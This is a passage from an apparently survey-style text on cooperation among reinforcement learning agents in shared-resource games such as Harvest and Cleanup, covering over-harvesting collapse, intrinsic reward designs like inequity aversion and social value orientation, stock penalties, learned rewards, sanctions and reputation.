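| 1 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| 0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |

At either end of the diagram, nobody gains by switching. If the other four all take 10, the fifth does far better by also taking 10, so universal restraint is an equilibrium. If they all take 12, the fifth does slightly better by taking 12, so universal over-harvesting is an equilibrium too. The curves cross between two and three restrained neighbours. The lake meets all the conditions for a dilemma, but the motive to over-harvest is fear, not greed.

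However, a Schelling diagram covers only the policies included in it. A fisher who takes 10 tonnes a month through November and 20 in December lands 130 tonnes while four neighbours fish with restraint, so adding that policy to the lake brings greed back.

Perolat and colleagues drew a diagram comparing agents that use the tagging beam with agents that don't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, however many of the others tagged, so the only equilibrium has everyone tagging. Yet the average return across all twelve agents was highest when five tagged and seven did not. The group did better with some tagging than with no tagging because tagging keeps down the number of agents picking apples.

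That diagram compares tagging with not tagging, so it does not directly measure the temptation to over-harvest. Hughes and colleagues built one that does, by blocking some agents from picking apples in sparse areas and letting the rest pick anywhere. Guo and colleagues took cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. In their open orchard, a single defector did severe damage because it took the last apple in patch after patch. They found fear without greed there, as on the lake. An agent did better by cooperating as long as all the others did. In Cleanup they found greed, since an agent can skip the cleaning once enough others are doing it.

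*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports instead that the payoffs in two-agent Harvest form a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has both fear and greed, and that this depends on how many apples there are and how fast they regrow. If agents over-harvest only out of fear, convincing each one that the others will hold back may be enough. If greed is also present, an agent will still take too much even when it can trust the others, so its payoff has to change. Anyone who alters the map, the group size or the regrowth rates should therefore redraw the diagram.

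### Twelve learners in one orchard

In the founding experiment, Perolat and colleagues trained twelve independent learners together on the large open map. Each was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action and learns from stored experience. The agents began by acting at random and gradually relied more on what they had learned.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful only because the agents were unskilled at collecting them. The agents wandered about and picked whatever they came across, and the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. Perolat and colleagues call this phase naivety. Average harvest time was already falling as the agents learned to head for the densest patches.

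The collapse began at around episode 900, with no change to the game or the rewards. By then the agents had become so good at picking apples that the patches had no time to recover, and in a typical episode the agents had stripped the whole map by about step 500. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

A baseline has to run until the agents are competent enough to destroy the resource, and preferably well beyond that. An experimenter who stopped at episode 800 would have seen a healthy orchard, a large harvest and almost no conflict, and could easily have concluded that self-interested agents preserve a shared resource.

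From about episode 1,500, the harvest began to recover. Agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves. They then began tagging when apples were less scarce, and eventually when apples were plentiful. Conflict kept rising, while the total harvest and the average harvest time rose to slightly above their original levels. In late episodes, apples remained in the orchard until the end.

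### Recovery by removal

The patches lasted because the agents kept firing on one another, not because they had learned to share. Each hit took a rival out for 25 steps, so one hit about every six steps is enough to keep four of the twelve agents out of the orchard at any time. The other eight could pick freely without exhausting the patches.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from runs in which Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam. Average harvest time ended considerably lower than in the runs with the beam, and the agents frequently ran out of apples before the end of the episode. If the agents had been learning restraint, the orchard should have recovered without the beam too.

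Removal can help in a second way, by giving an agent control of a territory. In an experiment that isolated this effect, only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and kept a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven, under the same regrowth rule, roamed over the rest of the map and depleted it, and each collected less than the agent with the territory. Restraint therefore appeared only where an agent could expect to pick the apples it spared, as it had for the agent that was alone from the start.

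After that experiment, in which one agent had an advantage, the researchers gave every agent the beam and used walls to vary how easily an agent could hold a territory. Each region had a single entrance on one map and extra entrances on another, while a third map had no inner walls. Equality was lowest with single entrances, which made it easiest to keep others out. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time, until the others caught up. The others never caught up on a further single-entrance map where one region had denser apples. With several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

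These results concern how the apples are divided, and the evidence that territory preserves them comes mainly from the experiment with a lone tagger. Together, the experiments support the familiar economic idea that an owner has reason to look after a resource. But the owner in these runs was whichever agent happened to learn first, and the others received no compensation. The beam also preserved the orchard by keeping some agents idle in time-out, which would be a drawback for a group of agents with work to do.

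### Why independent learning fails

The most basic problem, which the fishers also faced in November, is that an agent has to share whatever it leaves. With twelve equally quick agents, an agent gains from sparing an apple only if that apple leads to more than twelve others. Better learning does not remove this problem, because the agent is calculating its own gain correctly.

The delay before the loss appears makes the problem worse, as it did for the fisher who took 11 tonnes. Hughes and colleagues tested timing by adding a reward that responded to unequal harvests. In Harvest, this reward led agents to police over-harvesting effectively only if it arrived while the over-harvesting was happening. But delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the lone agent faced the same regrowth rule and still learned to preserve its apples.

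The other agents also keep changing, so stored experience can mislead an agent. In the Gathering experiments of Leibo and colleagues, the store held 100,000 steps by default, or about a hundred episodes, so an agent could still be learning from games against slower rivals. When an agent tries leaving apples, the others usually aren't doing the same, so they pick what it leaves. Restraint looks worthwhile only if several agents try it at about the same time and keep it up long enough to see the result, and random exploration rarely leads them to do that.

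### What later experiments found

Other experiments have reproduced the collapse. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained independent agents with A2C, another standard algorithm, and the agents' harvest rose to a peak, then dropped and settled at a lower level. Guo and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from recent experience. With individual rewards, the agents reached a return of 67 in the open orchard and left an average of 0.91 apples on the map. When all the agents shared one reward, the same algorithm reached 420 and left about 24 apples, so the orchard could have supported a much larger harvest.

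*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the same failure among seven independent PPO learners. Agents that also gave weight to how the others were doing collected twice as much and picked their apples four times as late on average.

The recovery is much less well established. Later experiments by Wei and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues, and Mohamed and colleagues could not have reproduced it, because they used beams that impose fines. A fine can deter an agent from over-harvesting, but it does not remove any agents from the orchard. The lack of a recovery in those experiments is therefore not evidence against the original result.

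Two studies from 2026 come closer to a fair test, since both kept the time-out. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original pattern with DQN agents, including the recovery. But they found that PPO agents collapsed into over-harvesting and stayed there, even with longer training and different settings. They suggest that PPO is at a disadvantage because it learns only from recent play. Once every agent is over-harvesting, a PPO agent's recent experience contains nothing else, whereas a DQN agent can still learn from stored experience of better periods.

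That explanation is plausible but cannot be complete. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent DQN agents, which do store past experience, and report no recovery. The average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then declined to roughly 50, while the average harvest time fell from about step 480 to about step 260. Training continued past 5,000 episodes, more than three times as long as the original agents took to begin recovering. These agents were also less peaceful than the ones Wu and Silva trained with a reputation system, so they did use the beam. Tagging evidently does not guarantee recovery. The map, the number of agents and the size of their view all differed from the original, and any of these differences could be responsible.

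The original three phases are best treated as one possible course of training. Collapse is the expected result for competent independent learners across several algorithms and versions of the game. Recovery depends on having a beam that removes agents, and even with one it depends on details that nobody has yet identified. A study that compares a new training method with independent learners should state which beam and regrowth rates it used and show the baseline's whole training curve, because almost any alternative will look good next to a baseline whose training stopped mid-collapse.

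A fixed orchard is also a weak test because agents can become good at one regrowth rule without learning anything general about restraint. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a version of Harvest that draws hidden rules from about 60 million possible sets. Apples come in several colours and stages of ripeness, and the stage that gives the most reward may not be the one that regrows fastest. The game also includes a scripted agent that eats apples as soon as it can, as a low baseline. The researchers have so far used the game to evaluate language models. Every model scored above the scripted agent, but every team eventually exhausted its apples.

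## Changing what each agent is rewarded for

An independent learner strips the orchard because its reward doesn't include the harm its picking does to the other agents. A designer can correct this in training by adding an intrinsic reward to the environment's reward or by replacing it. Most of the evidence comes from small neural networks playing Harvest and similar games, though researchers have also tried training language models with moral rewards.

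In the formulas below, rᵢ is the reward agent i gets from the environment, uᵢ is the reward it learns from, and N is the number of agents.

### Sharing the catch

The simplest change pays every agent the group's average:

uᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ rⱼ

A shared reward gives each fisher on the 100-tonne lake a reason not to overfish in November. When fishers were rewarded only for their own catch, taking an extra tonne earned a fisher 1 tonne immediately, while leaving it brought that fisher only 0.4 tonnes in December. Under a shared reward, taking the tonne adds 0.2 to everyone's reward and leaving it adds 0.4. Training requires a record of everyone's reward, but the agents can act without it afterwards.

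A full merger of rewards is more than November requires. Each agent can instead keep a share s of its own reward and split the rest equally among the others:

uᵢ = s·rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

At s = 1 the agents are selfish, and at s = 1/N they have the shared reward. In November, taking the tonne is worth s to the fisher, while leaving it is worth 0.4 whatever s is, because the five fishers split the extra fish equally. Leaving the tonne is therefore better for the fisher when s is below 0.4, which means valuing a neighbour's tonne at more than three-eighths of one's own. The designer fixes the split in advance, unlike in schemes where agents choose whom to reward.

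Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the largest s that still resolves a dilemma. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates this value for matrix games and gives 3/4 for a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. For a version of Harvest, Willis and colleagues had to find it by training. They added selfish PPO agents to the orchard one at a time. Groups of two to four sustained the apple supply, but it collapsed with five to seven agents. They then lowered s in steps for the seven selfish agents, which is harder than starting with untrained ones because the agents have to unlearn over-harvesting. The group's return was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, and lowering s further did not increase it. At 0.29, an agent values an apple collected by another agent at two-fifths of one it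 collects itself.

That figure does not hold on other maps. Guo and colleagues varied how much weight an agent gave another agent's reward relative to its own, on three Harvest maps and in Cleanup, the game where agents have to clean the water before apples grow.

| Weight on another agent's reward | Open orchard | Two rooms, one entrance each | Two rooms, two entrances each | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
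| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 | 1,310 |
| 1 (shared reward) | 420 | 338 | 342 | 970 |

A weight of a quarter nearly triples the return in the rooms with single entrances but barely changes it in the open orchard. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder to learn where nothing divides the apples up. The gap between 393 and 420 is within the variation between runs, so the open orchard may not need a fully shared reward, but it clearly needs more sharing than the rooms do. A weight tuned on one map will give a lower return on another, and a study that reports only the tuned map won't show the drop.

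In Cleanup, full sharing does worse than half sharing. Under a shared reward, an agent is rewarded for apples it had nothing to do with, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. It is also rewarded even when it does nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. This happened in Wei and colleagues' two-agent version of Cleanup, where one agent did the cleaning and the other picked nearly all the apples in all ten runs with a shared reward. Equality, computed from the environment's own rewards, was 0.06.

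Idle agents are harder to spot in a commons, because an agent that has stopped working leaves apples on the tree just as a restrained one does. The stock and the reserve gap can both look healthy, but equality and median return will be low. Total return may not reveal the problem. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, one agent working alone collected more than the seven trained agents ever did together, so under a shared reward all seven would have scored higher if six had done nothing.

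### Penalising unequal shares

Inequity aversion keeps each agent's own reward and subtracts a penalty for differences. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The weight α applies when agent i is behind another agent and β when it is ahead. Agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing rewards step by step would mostly measure luck. The formula therefore compares running totals in which older rewards fade:

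eⱼ(t) = γλ·eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here λ and the discount factor γ together set how fast old rewards fade. The method requires every agent's reward at every step. Hughes and colleagues also let the agents observe one another's running totals, so these agents would need the totals after training too.

Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose γλ = 0.9 and one of five agents has been picking apples faster than the rest. At this step it picks another and the other four pick none.

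| | Greedy agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Running total before the step | 4 | 2 |
| After fading | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Reward at this step | 1 | 0 |
| New running total | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Penalty | 0.05 × 2.8 = 0.14 | (5/4) × 2.8 = 3.5 |
| Reward to learn from | 0.86 | −3.5 |

The greedy agent loses very little reward, while the agents that held back lose more. They can reduce that loss by picking more apples themselves or by firing the beam, which in this version takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. If one of them fires at the next step, it falls a point behind each of the three bystanders and moves about 46 points ahead of the greedy agent, which also carries a small penalty. Its reward for that step is about −5.3, compared with −4.4 if it had done nothing while the greedy agent picked again. By the following step, however, firing is slightly better, with a two-step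 total of about −9.2 against −9.6. An agent penalized for being behind therefore has a reason to police over-harvesting, even though it gains no apples by doing so.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two dislikes separately, in groups of five agents trained with A3C, a relative of the A2C algorithm. In Harvest, the dislike of being behind raised the return and made the harvest last much longer, even when only one of the five agents had it. The fines produced this effect, but they also cancelled much of the gain, so returns were far below what the apples alone would have given. Evaluations of such systems should report apples collected and return net of fines separately, because the apple count alone makes the system look efficient. The dislike of being ahead brought only a small improvement in Harvest.

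In Cleanup the results were reversed. Agents that disliked being ahead settled into a pattern where two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the dislike of being behind didn't help. The researchers' explanation is that an agent ahead of the others can quickly shrink its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for them, while fining an idle neighbour does nothing to make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, an agent that is ahead has to learn which apples to leave alone, and its penalty is a noisy signal for learning this. A fine is a clearer signal because it arrives right after the over-harvesting.

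The agents that disliked being ahead could also be exploited, and Cleanup went well only when they made up most of the group. Agents trained on shared rewards face the same risk. When Guo and colleagues put a selfish agent among cooperative ones in the open orchard, the cooperative agents tended to pick even less. In the rooms with single entrances, severe damage took more than one selfish agent, because a lone one that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other. Willis and colleagues ran a similar test on their map and found that an agent always earned more with the selfish policy, however many of the others cooperated. Exploitation can create a gap between the two types of agent while the group average still looks respectable, so a study should swap in at least one agent without the added reward and report returns for each type.

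Inequity aversion also does not penalize agents for depleting a resource equally. If five fishers each take 20 tonnes in January and empty the lake, nobody is ahead or behind, so the penalty is zero. Equal depletion is common in practice. In the two-agent Harvest of Wei and colleagues, selfish agents had an equality of 0.99 and left hardly any apples at the end. The inequity-averse pair collected 0.43 apples a step, fewer than the selfish pair's 0.49. That comparison used one random seed and a smaller group than the original, so it is weak evidence against the method, but it is consistent with the fishing example.

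### Aiming for a ratio between one's own reward and others'

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much weight a person gives to their own outcome and to other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an intrinsic reward by expressing the ratio as an angle:

θᵢ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

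uᵢ = rᵢ − w·|θ* − θᵢ|

The term r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other agents, θ* is the angle the designer sets as agent i's target, and w is how heavily missing that target counts. At 0° the agent gets all the reward, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get all of it. The designer has to know each agent's reward and the others' average, both smoothed over time.

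The angle depends only on the ratio, not the amounts. Five fishers taking 10 tonnes each are at 45°, and so are five fishers taking 20. A target of 45° therefore has the same limitation as inequity aversion, and only a higher target gives an agent a reason to leave fish for others.

McKee and colleagues tested this in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches and a patch stops regrowing for good once someone takes its last apple. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations all the agents had the same target angle, and in others their targets varied around an average.

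| Target angles | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations aiming for equal rewards achieved them but preserved the apples little better than selfish populations did. The all-altruist populations had the largest harvest in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of it. Most agents came close to their targets by leaving apples for others, and those few picked them. McKee and colleagues point out that total return does not show this inequality, and they use the median agent's return as a check.

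By that check, the mixed populations did better in HarvestPatch, with a median of 27.8 against 15.8 for populations with a single target. The researchers credit diversity, but they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so some of the gain may come from a target that is high without being extreme. Among mixed populations with high average targets, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch, which is a little evidence that diversity itself helps. They found no such effect in Cleanup.

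The most direct evidence of restraint is how one of the 75° populations played HarvestPatch. Agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, and they kept further away from other agents, which spread the picking across patches.

Altruistic agents can also harvest too little. In the open orchard of Guo and colleagues, agents with a 90° target had a return of 255 and left about 38 apples on the map. Agents with a shared reward had a return of 420 and left fewer apples. The altruistic agents would rank higher if only the remaining apples were counted, so their under-use is visible only in their lower return.

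The weight w also needs tuning. McKee and colleagues tried several values on all-altruist populations and chose 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. They then used those weights for every other population, which may have favoured the altruists.

Wei and colleagues combined altruism and fairness in one formula. For two agents it is

u = (a·Rₛ^ρ + (1 − a)·Rₒ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rₛ and Rₒ are the agent's own and the other agent's returns from that step onwards, a is the weight on itself, and ρ sets the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values take more off for inequality. Using future returns means that the comparison covers what an action leads to later, and training needs both agents' rewards up to the end of the episode.

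In two-agent Harvest, with a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, the agents collected 0.72 apples a step, compared with 0.58 for agents with a shared reward and 0.49 for selfish agents. They harvested at a steady pace throughout the episode, and equality was 0.96. These figures also come from a single seed. Most of the benefit seems to come from altruism (a) rather than fairness (ρ). At these settings, an agent that lands 120 tonnes while the other lands 60 values the outcome at about 76, compared with 78 if it had no concern for fairness. When the researchers varied ρ between 1 and −1 in groups of five, performance in Harvest hardly changed, whereas lowering a prevented the collapse. In Cleanup, the agents needed a stronger concern for fairness (ρ = 0.2), so here too the designer had to retune for each game.

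### Penalising a fall in the stock

All of these rewards value the resource only for what agents can harvest from it. Fishers who share the whole catch equally still have every reason to empty the lake in December. A penalty on the stock itself would give them a reason to stop:

uᵢ = rᵢ − k·max(0, S* − S)

Here S is the stock after the harvest, S* is the reference level from the reserve gap (50 tonnes on the lake), and k is the weight of the penalty. If four fishers on the full lake take 10 tonnes each, the fifth can take 10 without penalty, but an eleventh tonne adds a reward of 1 and a penalty of k. Any k above 1 therefore stops the fifth fisher at 10, even in December. The designer needs a reading of the stock and a good estimate of S*.

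Penalising a shortfall is safer than rewarding the stock directly. If the agents received a bonus of k for every tonne left in the water, with k above 1, a tonne in the lake would always be worth more to them than a tonne caught, and none of them would fish. The reserve gap would be zero, so the failure would show only in the catch. Setting S* too high causes a milder form of the same problem.

Research on side effects offers a version that doesn't need S*. A side effect, in this literature, is a change that an AI system makes to something its objective leaves out, such as a vase that a robot breaks on its way across a room. A common remedy, which Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, describe, subtracts a multiple of the distance between the actual state and a baseline:

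u = r − k·d(s, s′)

The baseline s′ can be the starting state, or the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. For a fishery, the designer could compare next month's stock with what it would have been if this fisher had not fished. On the full lake with four restrained neighbours, next month's stock returns to 100 whether the fisher takes 10 tonnes or none. An eleventh tonne lowers it to 98. With k above 0.5, the fisher does best to stop at 10. Nobody has to work out the maximum sustainable yield, but the designer does need a model of regrowth.

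This penalty is easy to exploit, though. If the other four fishers free-ride by taking 12 tonnes each a month, it would hold the fifth to 2 tonnes. The stock would stay healthy, but the catch would be shared unequally.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measure the effect on other agents instead of on the environment. Their agent finishes its task before others begin, and its final reward includes what the state it leaves behind is worth to them:

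u = c₁·r + γc₂ Σ P(V)·V(s)

V(s) is the future reward another agent could expect from state s, P(V) is the probability that V is the right estimate, and c₁ and c₂ are "caring coefficients". The second term applies only at the end of the task. To penalise harm without rewarding help, the researchers replace V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. On a half-empty lake, this would give an agent credit for leaving as many fish as it found but no extra credit for leaving more, which reduces the incentive to under-use the lake.

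In one experiment, two agents act at the same time and both need the only key to a factory. The first agent is trained on its own reward, weighted by c₁, plus the second agent's reward as it accumulates, weighted by c₂. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ below about 0.011, the first agent leaves with the key, and the agents' individual rewards are −24 and −123. With a slightly higher c₂, it returns the key and the rewards are −25 and −33, so the first agent loses one point and the second gains 90. Above c₂ = 1, the first agent waits for the second to finish, and the rewards swap to −33 and −25, which leaves the total unchanged.

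These results are hard to apply to a commons. Only the first agent learns while the other follows a fixed policy, and the designer has to supply an estimate of what the other agent wants. The key also doesn't regrow, unlike a renewable resource. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) had noted that research on side effects dealt with single agents and left groups as an open problem. Since then, researchers have hardly tested stock penalties on renewable resources. The lake examples show what the formulas imply for a fisher who calculates correctly, but learning agents may behave differently.

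### Learning the reward from ranked episodes

Judging whether a whole episode went well can be easier than writing a reward for each step. Two studies from 2026 use this by ranking complete episodes and fitting a reward function to the ranking. If the predicted rewards in episodes x and y add up to Rₓ and Rᵧ, one common method sets the probability that x is the better episode at

P(x better than y) = exp(Rₓ) / (exp(Rₓ) + exp(Rᵧ))

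and adjusts the reward function until these probabilities match the ranking. New agents then train on the fitted reward.

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked episodes by resilience. They recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random on an 8 × 8 grid around one tree with 16 apples, and removed some of the apples halfway through. The resilience score compares each episode with an undisturbed one on apples eaten, apples remaining, inequality and the wait between meals. It combines these four measures with a harmonic mean, so a bad result on one sharply lowers the whole score.

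The researchers fitted 27 versions of the reward. Several produced agents that were resilient but ate very little, which is under-use again. The researchers caught this because they also looked at the harvest. The version they chose adds the usual point for an apple to a weighted sum of six features, including the number of apples remaining and how many are near each agent. The researchers picked the features by hand, and the method learned only the weights.

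In 500 longer test episodes with new kinds of disruption, agents with this reward took the last apple in 13.2 per cent of episodes, much less often than agents trained on apples alone, and they also ate more. On a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three trees, they took the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, against 25 of 50 for PPO with the plain reward, and ate an average of 22.9 apples against 16.7. The difference in the resilience score was not statistically significant on that grid, so the case for the method depends on how often agents took the last apple and how much they ate, which matter more than the score. This experiment also comes closest to testing a reward for the stock, but the stock is one of six features and its separate effect is unknown. The method needs a full view of the grid and the exact time of each disruption, which would rarely be available in a real fishery.

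Caftory and colleagues studied agents that each see only part of the environment. A shared reward model takes one agent's view and action and predicts a reward for that step. The model is trained on a ranking based on a group metric, such as efficiency or equality, which the agents never see. PPO agents that stayed in collapse with the plain apple reward escaped it with the predicted reward.

One version of the model trained on all the agents' records from an episode together. It learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours, although nobody had programmed the regrowth rule into it. A second version, trained on one agent's record at a time, didn't learn this distinction, but its agents also avoided the collapse, so the lower reward for isolated apples can't fully explain why the agents avoided it. In the second version, equality declined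 steadily when the ranking used efficiency alone. Ranking by efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high without reducing efficiency. These results come from five runs in a single environment.

A fitted reward also has the same faults as the metric used for the ranking. One of the metrics Caftory and colleagues use is average harvest time, which gives a higher score for emptying the lake in December than for fishing with restraint all year. Ranking by the final stock alone would have the opposite fault, because a year in which nobody fished would rank highest.

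## Letting agents reward and punish one another

If agents can fine, shun or pay one another, over-harvesting can become unprofitable even though an apple still earns its picker 1 point. The designer then doesn't have to build concern for others into each agent's reward. On the 100-tonne lake, a fisher who takes an extra tonne in November ends up 0.6 tonnes ahead, so a fine of more than 0.6 tonnes removes the gain if the neighbours always catch the offender. If they catch the offender only half the time, the fine has to exceed 1.2 tonnes.

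But the punisher loses something too. Suppose that issuing a fine takes fishing time worth 0.5 tonnes. Deterring the extra tonne saves each of the four neighbours 0.4 tonnes, so none of them gains by issuing the fine, even though it would save them 1.6 tonnes in total. If the lost fishing time were worth only 0.3 tonnes, each neighbour would gain by issuing the fine but would gain more if another neighbour did it. Agents therefore free-ride on each other's enforcement as well as each other's restraint.

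The agents in the original Harvest didn't have this problem, because removing a rival left more apples for the agent that fired. But that incentive leads agents to fire at competitors whether or not they over-harvest. Most methods that target punishment better do so by adding a reward, so they are more like the intrinsic rewards of the previous section than they first appear.

### Learning what the group punishes

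Agents can learn from a fine only if they can tell what it was for. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had agents work this out from a public record. Whenever one agent is close enough to fire a beam at another, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Holding fire counts as approval. Training then works like this:

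1. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish the agent in view.
2. The agent gets a bonus, α, for firing when the classifier puts the chance of punishment at 50 per cent or more, and a penalty, β, for firing when the chance is lower. Holding fire earns nothing.
3. The agent learns from the environment's reward plus these bonuses and penalties, so it learns to punish as the group does and to avoid behaviour that the group punishes.
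4. After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, the classifier stops learning.

The bonus addresses free-riding on enforcement. In the larger of two test games, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, while a berry was worth 1 or 2, so an agent that punishes in line with the group recovers part of what it loses by aiming instead of eating. This works as long as one designer controls all the agents. If they belonged to different owners, an owner could gain by leaving out the bonus and letting everyone else's agents do the punishing.

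The larger game, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and 384 berry sites. Berries of each colour grow faster as that colour fills more of the field, so a field of one colour produces three times as much as an even split among three colours. Agents can replant sites, but planting takes time away from eating, and half the agents prefer red berries while half prefer green. The game tests whether the group can settle on a colour and share the work, not whether it preserves a stock. Agents that eat without planting tend to turn grey, which makes free-riders easy to spot.

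In 20 runs, groups using the classifier raised the leading colour's share to more than half the field on average. They also earned more than ordinary learners, even counting their losses from punishment. They fired about as often as ordinary learners, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they hit. In the second game, a version of Cleanup, agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record.

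The method amplifies whatever the agents happen to punish early in training. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. A bad norm could do more harm in a commons. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest pattern may simply be firing at any agent that might compete for a visible berry. An orchard group that amplified this pattern would protect whoever reached the apples first but would not help conserve the apples.

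Agents can also learn rules without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer the rules by watching how experienced agents behave, and newcomers sustain them as the population changes. These agents comply with the rules they infer, so the experiments don't show what would motivate an agent to comply if it gained by breaking them.

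### What arbitrary rules teach

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies how agents learn to enforce a rule that is built into the game. The agents collect 24 kinds of berry, worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent collects it, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. Like the fisher who takes 11 tonnes a month, the agent suffers the loss long after the action that caused it.

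An agent that hits another with the beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. In runs with a rule, an agent that eats a forbidden berry appears to the others in a different colour, and whoever hits it collects the 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents therefore have no reason to leave enforcement to others. Enforcement does require skill, because hitting an unmarked agent loses 20 points. Using the beam produces a net gain only if more than 57 per cent of the hits land on marked agents. The group as a whole loses 20 points even when the punishment is correct.

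A rule against the poisonous berry helped, because an immediate fine is much easier to learn from than a delayed illness. Adding a second rule, against a harmless berry, made agents learn faster and more reliably both to punish and to comply. Köster and colleagues expected this because a second forbidden berry gives agents more practice at spotting and hitting offenders, and those skills carry over to enforcing the rule against the poisonous berry. The benefit appeared in the middle stages of training, so it may matter little to a designer who can train agents for longer.

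The experiment suggests that agents might not learn to enforce a harvest limit if they rarely see violations, because they would get little practice at punishing them. It does not show that punishment can preserve a scarce resource, since the berries in this game regrow quickly.

### Reputation in human and agent groups

Reputation can discourage free-riding without anyone giving up reward to punish others. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, tested this in Cleanup with 120 people in groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in which every player had a distinct colour and a visible record of recent cleaning, and seven in which the other players all looked alike. People cleaned more and earned more when the others could identify them. Players could also fine one another, which took 4 points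 from the punisher and 40 from the target.

The researchers then trained 120 agents for each condition, also in groups of five, with this reward:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α·max(c̄ − cᵢ, 0) − β·max(cᵢ − c̄, 0)

Here cᵢ is how much agent i has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group average. The formula resembles inequity aversion, but it compares contributions instead of harvests. The researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20. If four agents have cleaned 10 units each and the fifth has cleaned none, the average is 8. With α and β at the midpoints of their ranges, the idle agent loses 21.6 and each of the others loses 0.36.

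The agents showed the same difference between conditions as the people did. The human result is stronger evidence, because nobody programmed the participants to care about their reputations. The agents were expected to clean less when it was hidden who had cleaned, because this also disrupted the information that their added reward depended on. Less predictably, both people and agents took turns at the river when they were identifiable, instead of dividing it into territories.

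In a later account of the same work, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that the added reward is never positive and was small compared with the reward from apples by the end of training. They conclude that it works by helping the group discover that cleaning is worthwhile, not by making agents altruistic. They also note that the method assumes every agent already knows that cleaning is the behavior that matters.

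Anastassacos, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reputation mechanism alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate, but could when combined with intrinsic rewards. The choice of reward also matters. Like inequity aversion, the formula above penalizes nobody when nobody cleans, because everyone is then at the average.

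### Gossip in the orchard

Wu and Silva avoided this weakness by judging conduct against the state of the orchard. Their ten agents each hold an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1, and update it from what they see:

- Taking one of the last two apples in the observer's view counts as −1, and standing next to such an apple without taking it counts as +1.
- If the observer sees no apples at all, every agent in view gets −1.
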